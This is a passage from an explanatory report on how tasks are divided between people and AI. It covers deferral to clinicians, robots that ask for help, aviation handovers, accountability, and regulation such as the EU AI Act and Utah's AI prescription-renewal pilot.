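Google DeepMind and its partners applied the idea to medicine with CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023). CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and does not use the image. It needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and what turned out to be true for a set of past patients. From these it learns the range of scores in which clinicians have been more reliable than the AI. A new patient whose score falls in that range goes to a clinician, and the AI decides the other cases.

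On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard method of two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems the researchers tested.

A Dutch study, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2025), tested a simpler rule on 41,469 past examinations. The AI decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This would have reduced the radiologists' reading by 38%, with almost the same numbers of recalls and detected cancers. The rule is closer to rejection learning than to learning to defer, because it doesn't estimate how well the radiologists would do on a particular image.

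The CoDoC and Dutch results were calculated from old records, in which clinicians had read every case. The researchers had to assume that clinicians would read the difficult cases just as well if they saw no others.

### Robots that ask which bowl you meant

A robot often needs help because an instruction is ambiguous, and not because a person is more skilled. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, was an early system for such cases. It uses a language model to plan the robot's actions, and Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robots That Ask for Help* how it decides when to ask:

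1. The language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers ran the model on a few hundred situations in which they knew the right action, and recorded the score it gave that action.
3. They chose a success rate, such as 85%, and found a cutoff that the right action's score had reached in at least that share of the situations.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that reaches the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

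With a cutoff of 0.2, if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both stay on the list, so the robot asks the person which to use. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl, it might score 0.9 and the metal bowl 0.05, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the model's raw scores are badly calibrated, because the cutoff corrects for that. With a cutoff set for 85%, the list will contain the right action at least 85% of the time on average, if new situations resemble those used to set the cutoff. Because this is an average, the robot could do much worse on one unusual kind of request and still reach 85% overall by doing better on common ones. In the researchers' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

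KnowNo assumes that the person will choose correctly, so it doesn't estimate their ability. That assumption is reasonable when the robot asks which bowl the person wants, but less so when it asks which cable is live.

Later work has tried to make the questions fewer and better timed. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the language model look up earlier examples of reasoning about ambiguous or unsafe requests before it scores the options, which reduced unnecessary questions. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) deals with robots whose models produce movements directly, without a list of options. It tracks how the model's uncertainty changes over time and learns which patterns mean the robot needs help. This predicted the need for help much better than a single overall uncertainty score.

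### AI agents that delegate to people

An AI agent can hand over part of a job to a person and carry on with the rest. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, treats this as an open problem because researchers still have to work out how an agent should decide what to hand over and how handovers affect the people who receive them. One compromise it describes is conditional delegation, in which people and agents agree in advance on the kinds of case where the agent is trustworthy, and a person handles all the others.

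Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out a much broader framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They want agents to be able to delegate to people or other agents, and to change their choice partway through if the work goes badly. An agent should weigh not only the likely quality of the result, but also how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily someone can check the result.

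For example, an agent organising a conference might draft the invitations itself, since anyone can correct a draft. It should ask a person before sending them, because sending is irreversible. If a draft fails a check, the agent can give the job to another agent. If something goes wrong in a serious and irreversible step, the first agent should stop or call a person.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that two barely qualified workers might pass a task back and forth, so they suggest waiting periods or rising fees for repeated handovers. They say an agent should do small, routine tasks itself, because arranging the delegation may take more effort than the tasks are worth. To limit approval fatigue, an agent should interrupt people only for uncertain or consequential steps. The framework is a proposal, and they report no experiment that tests it.

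Tang and colleagues tested part of the idea in their small experiment with trip planners and story writers. Their agent called on a person only when the person had an ability or information it lacked, or had the authority to decide. The trip plans were 87% accurate with the agent, compared with 73% when people directed an ordinary assistant themselves. Story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort with the agent. Trip planners also reported less, but that difference could have been due to chance.

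The deferral rule does not account for the third reason for calling on a person, which is that some decisions are theirs by right. A traveller has the right to decide how much of their own money to spend, even if the agent would spend it more wisely. A system that hands over only the cases a person is likely to handle better would therefore make some of these decisions itself, unless its designers reserved them for the person.

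Cheng and Cheng propose a separate service to handle requests once an agent decides to ask a person. The service would find the right person, send them the request through a suitable channel and return the answer. Each request would include what the agent has done so far, what it proposes to do and how confident it is. A company could then set its approval rules once for all its agents, instead of building them into each one.

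### Can the system estimate who will do better?

Deferral works only if the machine's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in 1,000 cases but is right in only 700, while a person would be right in 800. The machine keeps all 1,000 cases and makes 300 errors instead of the person's 200. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong.

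Confidence that is accurate on average isn't enough either. Suppose a machine reports 90% confidence in each of 600 cases and is right in 540, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But 500 of the cases are a common type, of which it gets 490 right, and 100 are a rare type, of which it gets 50 right. A person who is right 80% of the time on both types should take all the rare cases, which would prevent 30 errors. The machine won't hand over any of them, because its confidence is 90% for both types.

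The person's accuracy is harder to estimate. If a radiologist is right around 80% of the time on one type of case, measuring that accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases with a confirmed diagnosis. For a rare disease, collecting that many could take a whole career. A hospital can pool results from all its radiologists, but the rule will then send some cases to people who are worse at them than average. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick (2022) showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that Mozannar and Sontag's training method could give badly calibrated estimates of whether the expert would be right, and proposed an alternative that gives better ones.

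Even a good estimate goes out of date as people tire or lose practice and the model changes. To keep it current, the hospital could send people a random sample of the cases the machine would otherwise handle, though this would take time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep their skills. The sampled cases could also serve this purpose.

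### What it is like to receive only the hard cases

A person who receives only the cases a system defers no longer sees the easy ones, which used to provide a sense of what is normal, and the remaining cases take longer. If the system defers 10% of cases, and each takes three times as long as the average case did, the person still has 30% of the original work. Cutting the staff by 90% would therefore leave too few people to do it.

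How the system hands over a case can also affect the person's answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested different messages using data from wildlife conservation. People did significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Knowing that a case is difficult seems to make people look more carefully, while seeing the machine's doubtful guess may mislead them. A request like the one Cheng and Cheng propose, which includes the agent's preferred action and confidence, might therefore sometimes worsen the person's judgment.

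A person who takes over a task in progress also has to find out what has happened so far. Bainbridge's plant operators did this by arriving early. A radiologist who receives an X-ray needs less preparation, because the whole case is on the screen. Someone who takes over an agent's work at step 60 may have to reconstruct the first 59 steps.

Deferred cases can also arrive all at once, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. A rule that compares only the accuracy of the person and the machine would keep handing cases to people who had no time for them.

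### Who is flying the plane?

When control can pass back and forth during an action, the person and the machine may operate on different assumptions about who has it or what the other is doing. Inagaki illustrates this with two crashes. In one, near Strasbourg, the pilots of an Airbus A320 intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer had received a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended roughly four times as fast as the pilots intended. The instruments showed what was happening, but the pilots did not notice.

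In 1994, a pilot about to land an Airbus A300 at Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for breaking off the landing. The autopilot began to climb. The pilot knew the mode was on but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and pushed the nose down to continue the landing. The autopilot corrected for the push as if it were a disturbance, pulling up harder, so the pilot pushed harder too. Both were competent to fly the aircraft, but the pilot was trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb.

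Drivers can face the same problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. If another car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and will brake. If the system is still following the first car, neither the driver nor the system brakes. Inagaki therefore wants the display to show which car the system is following, not just that the system is on.

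Frequent switching can disrupt people's performance. Very short cycles did so in one experiment that Inagaki cites, in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

Handing over separate cases avoids most of this confusion. If a hospital sends an X-ray either to a radiologist or to the machine, only one of them reads it, so the other can't interfere. This is a good reason to start case-by-case allocation with self-contained decisions, and to be much more careful with driving, flying or an agent's half-finished work.

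### Who controls the switch?

One common principle in aviation is that the person, not the system, should always have the final say over a handover. Inagaki tested this mathematically for an engine failure during takeoff. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should stop, and above it, take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake, and the alert may be false.

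He found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. A better display, showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", would help a pilot who kept full authority. But in an experiment, switching authority between the pilot and the computer led to more accurate decisions than a better display alone.

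The best arrangement also depends on the goal. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, in which a computer and an operator shared the steps. They finished fastest at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it in time. The operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acts and then reports what it did.

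For military robots, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested starting with systems that leave authority with the operator. Such a system would either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. The exception was some safety responses, which the system could carry out without permission. These are levels 5, 6 and 7 again, applied to the handover instead of the task.

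Another option is to give the decision to a third party. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, trained a software manager to choose which member of a mixed team should act. It learned from the team's observed performance and did significantly better than the other methods they tried. But someone still has to define good performance and decide whether the people on the team can overrule the manager.

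Deciding case by case therefore still depends on choices people make in advance. Someone who sets KnowNo's success rate at 85% instead of 99% accepts that the robot will put the wrong bowl in the microwave more often in exchange for asking fewer questions. A hospital that uses a deferral rule similarly has to weigh missed cancers against radiologists' time, and has to do so again whenever the software changes.

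## Who answers for the outcome, and can rules keep up with capability?

A hospital that adopts a deferral rule chooses which mistakes to risk. A patient harmed by one of them will probably know only the name of the doctor on the record. That doctor may get the blame for a mistake they had no real chance to prevent.

### The person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

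One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found serious faults in the equipment, training and management as well as in the operators' actions, but many people remember the accident as operator error.

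The aftermath of the Tempe crash followed a similar pattern. Investigators blamed both the operator and Uber's decisions, but in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family.

### Oversight on paper

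Legislators can create moral crumple zones by requiring oversight that people can't carry out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

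Laws also often fail to specify what the person in the loop is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes nine jobs. A person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry liability. They may also slow the process down, serve as proof that someone did something, preserve a human job, or help users deal with the system.

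Someone who corrects errors needs time and independent information, while someone who only carries liability needs little more than a signature and insurance. If a law requires "human review" without specifying which role the reviewer must fill, a company can have someone sign off and let the public assume that person has checked for errors and corrected them.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. When a system is said to have a human in the loop, they advise asking what effect that person has on decisions and what evidence supports it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. They also note that an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement.

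Their test works well for a person whose job is to correct errors, but a person whose job is to be accountable would fail it, even though that job has a real purpose. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* that when an autonomous system does harm that nobody intended or could foresee, American law leaves it unclear who, if anyone, is liable. If a named doctor is accountable, the patient can sue them and a court can question them. The doctor also has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to refuse to sign for a tool they don't trust.

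This reply works only if the doctor can refuse without losing their job. Otherwise, the doctor carries the risk without being able to reduce it. Victims also need someone who can pay, which can be the company, as with the maker of IDx-DR. A rule can require both a named person and a liable company, so the need for accountability doesn't justify placing all of it on the person nearest the failure.

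### How four rules move a task

Lawmakers have tried three main approaches: reserving a decision for people, requiring capable oversight, and handing over a task in stages. The table compares examples of each. The examples in the last two rows rely on evidence collected along the way.

| Rule | What moves a task to the machine | Who judges the evidence | How the task can move back |
|---|---|---|---|
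| California's insurance law and Illinois's therapy law | A change in the law | The legislature | It never left the person |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Nothing in the article, which covers how people oversee systems already in use | Mostly the maker, subject to regulators | The overseer can stop the system, and regulators can order its withdrawal |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Agreement with physicians over a set number of renewals | The company's physicians, then the state | The state can end the pilot at any time |
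| The FDA's change control plans | Tests set out in advance, for updates within the device's existing use | The maker, under a plan that the FDA has authorised | The maker withholds an update that fails, and the FDA can order a recall |

### Reserving the decision

Health insurers use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, a California law has barred this software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law doesn't stop software from approving a request. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas patients can lose treatment if a request is wrongly denied.

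But a licensed professional can make the decision without really reviewing the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer program to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so reviews like that would break the California law. The law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to examine an insurer's records to detect such reviews.

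Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars companies from offering AI therapy and licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks such as transcribing sessions. Violators can be fined up to $10,000.

Neither law specifies how good a machine would have to become before the rule changed. That is reasonable if the decision belongs to a person by right. But if the rule exists because therapists are currently better at therapy, the ban may outlast its justification, which would hurt people who can't find a therapist. Utah, by contrast, is letting a company called Legion Health test AI that renews some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000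 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

### Requiring a capable overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
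- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

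Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A company could provide training, a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether they help the overseer catch errors. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, because a person can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion.

A regulator can't fill this gap by counting interventions, because a careful overseer who rightly does nothing leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. The regulator could tell them apart by planting errors and checking whether the overseer catches them.

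Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules a year later. An amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the recent pace, the leader on Epoch AI's index would change about ten times during the first delay, which is 16 months. Article 14 may still remain useful, because it describes what an overseer must be able to do and doesn't depend on any particular model's capabilities. But as models improve, makers will find it harder to give overseers those abilities.

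### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. A 2024 state law allows regulators to suspend particular rules for a company while they study its product. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, a renewal works like this:

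1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health.
4. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, excluding controlled substances, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Physician review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviewed each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician would review renewals after they went to the pharmacy. After that, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

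A physician who finds a mistake a week after the renewal can contact the patient and improve the system, but the patient may already have taken the wrong drug for a week. Baum and Laux call reviewing decisions afterward asynchronous oversight, because it shapes later decisions and not the one under review.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before moving to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have reached 250 mainly with allergy tablets and blood-pressure pills, and then stopped checking blood thinners in advance.

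### What the first results show

Doctronic's first five months of results became public in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons.

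Out of 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither physician's support.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had doubts. The second opinion could therefore only turn disagreements into agreements. If second physicians had also checked the renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

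Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's judgment was within the normal range for physicians. But agreement is a limited measure of safety, because physicians who disagree about a renewal can't all be right, and only patients' later health can show which of them were.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark. Legion's pilot requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would miss the 98% target on either way of counting.

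Even if physicians checked 1,250 renewals and found no dangerous mistakes, the state could be 95% confident only that such mistakes happen less than about once in 400 renewals. A program that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could still make more than 200 dangerous mistakes annually.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, and the company benefits if the system passes. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. It also noted that robust evidence of benefits was not yet available, because the state had left most measurements of benefits for later phases.

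Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. For the second phase, the agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. That sample would cover about 100 patients, which is far too few to find rare mistakes.

### The dispute with the medical board

In April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the program only after it launched. Its members argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgment, because the patient's health may have changed or the drug may no longer be working. The chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

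The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every refill, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board's role was advisory. They later formed a working group with the board.

The state's fuller defence is that ordinary refills often get little scrutiny too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with limited review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum concludes that requiring Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record would hold AI to a higher standard than several existing services. The office decided that Doctronic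 should encourage patients to share their records but not require them to.

This is a fair point about the rules, but it doesn't show that the AI is as safe as those services. The memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that an emergency doctor can examine them. It also concedes that the medical record matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

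The board's criticism led to changes. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposed that the AI ask patients about signs of bleeding before each refill and send anyone who reports one to a physician.

### Whose name is on the prescription?

Every refill carries a physician's name, including any that the AI later sends to a pharmacy without a physician reading it first. That looks like a moral crumple zone, but under the agreement the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public answers, which describe the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched".

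Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves.

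This division is fairer than leaving all the responsibility with the physician, because the company controls the system and should be responsible for its mistakes. But a physician who can't lose their licence over these refills has less reason to object to an unsafe system, so the state depends more on its own checks.

### Approving updates in advance

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found it too cautious. That may be sensible, but the tuned system isn't quite the one the physicians checked. If the company changes it during a phase, the count of 250 combines results from two versions.

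Since 2022, US law has allowed device makers to plan for such updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

Suppose a maker plans to retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans. The plan might require the new version to catch at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of scans, without raising more than a certain number of false alarms. Only a version that passes goes to hospitals. The FDA has judged the test in advance, so it doesn't have to review each update.

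Of these rules, this one probably comes closest to keeping pace with AI development, but it covers only changes that the maker can describe beforehand. The updated device must also keep its intended use. An update that makes stroke software more accurate could qualify, but one that lets it diagnose strokes without a radiologist would normally need a new application. The plans therefore let makers update a machine's performance within a fixed role, but generally don't let them change how the machine and the doctor divide the work. A general-purpose model is a poor fit because its maker can't list everything that an update might change.

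### Licensing software like a doctor

Some proposals would move that boundary by treating the software more like a doctor in training. New doctors pass examinations, then work for years under supervisors who check their work less as they improve. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues asked whether it was time to license clinical AI. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

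A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

The American Medical Association objects that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Cicero's director for health policy attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but their motives don't change the danger of a blood thinner to a patient with an ulcer.

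A more serious objection concerns whether the states or the FDA would be in charge. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The sponsor of Utah's law described the principle as "doctor, not device", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. If a state licence replaced FDA review, a company could choose the state with the easiest examination. The congressional bill would avoid this by requiring both state and FDA approval.

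Software also differs from a trainee in ways that affect supervision. A blind spot in widely used software endangers everyone who uses it, not just one trainee's patients. In other respects, software is easier to supervise, because an examiner can give it the same case a hundred times with small variations, and one correction can fix a mistake everywhere. A licence for software should therefore apply to a particular version and a short list of tasks, and require new tests after an update. Such a licence would resemble Utah's agreement combined with an FDA change control plan more than it would a medical licence.

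### Taking a task back

A rule that gives tasks to machines based on evidence also has to return them to people when the evidence changes. A fixed review schedule is too slow, since the Pentagon's yearly review of its autonomy directive, for example, could leave a known problem in place for months. California's regulator was able to bar Waymo's cars from freeways six days after three of them drove into a construction closure because it already had the power to restrict where they drove.

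Utah's newer pilots have a trigger of this kind. In one, run by Nolla Health, AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. The AI can move past this stage only if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it never misses a case that its rules exclude, such as a pregnant patient. A severe adverse event immediately sends every case back to physicians.

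Such a trigger works only if enough physicians are available. Suppose a program renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and a proper review takes three minutes. Checking 5% of them takes 25 hours, which one doctor could fit around other work, but checking them all takes 500 hours, the work of about three full-time doctors. Oskowitz hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. If a company has hired only enough physicians to check the sample, returning to full review would delay medicines that patients take every day, and the state would be under pressure to leave the AI in charge.
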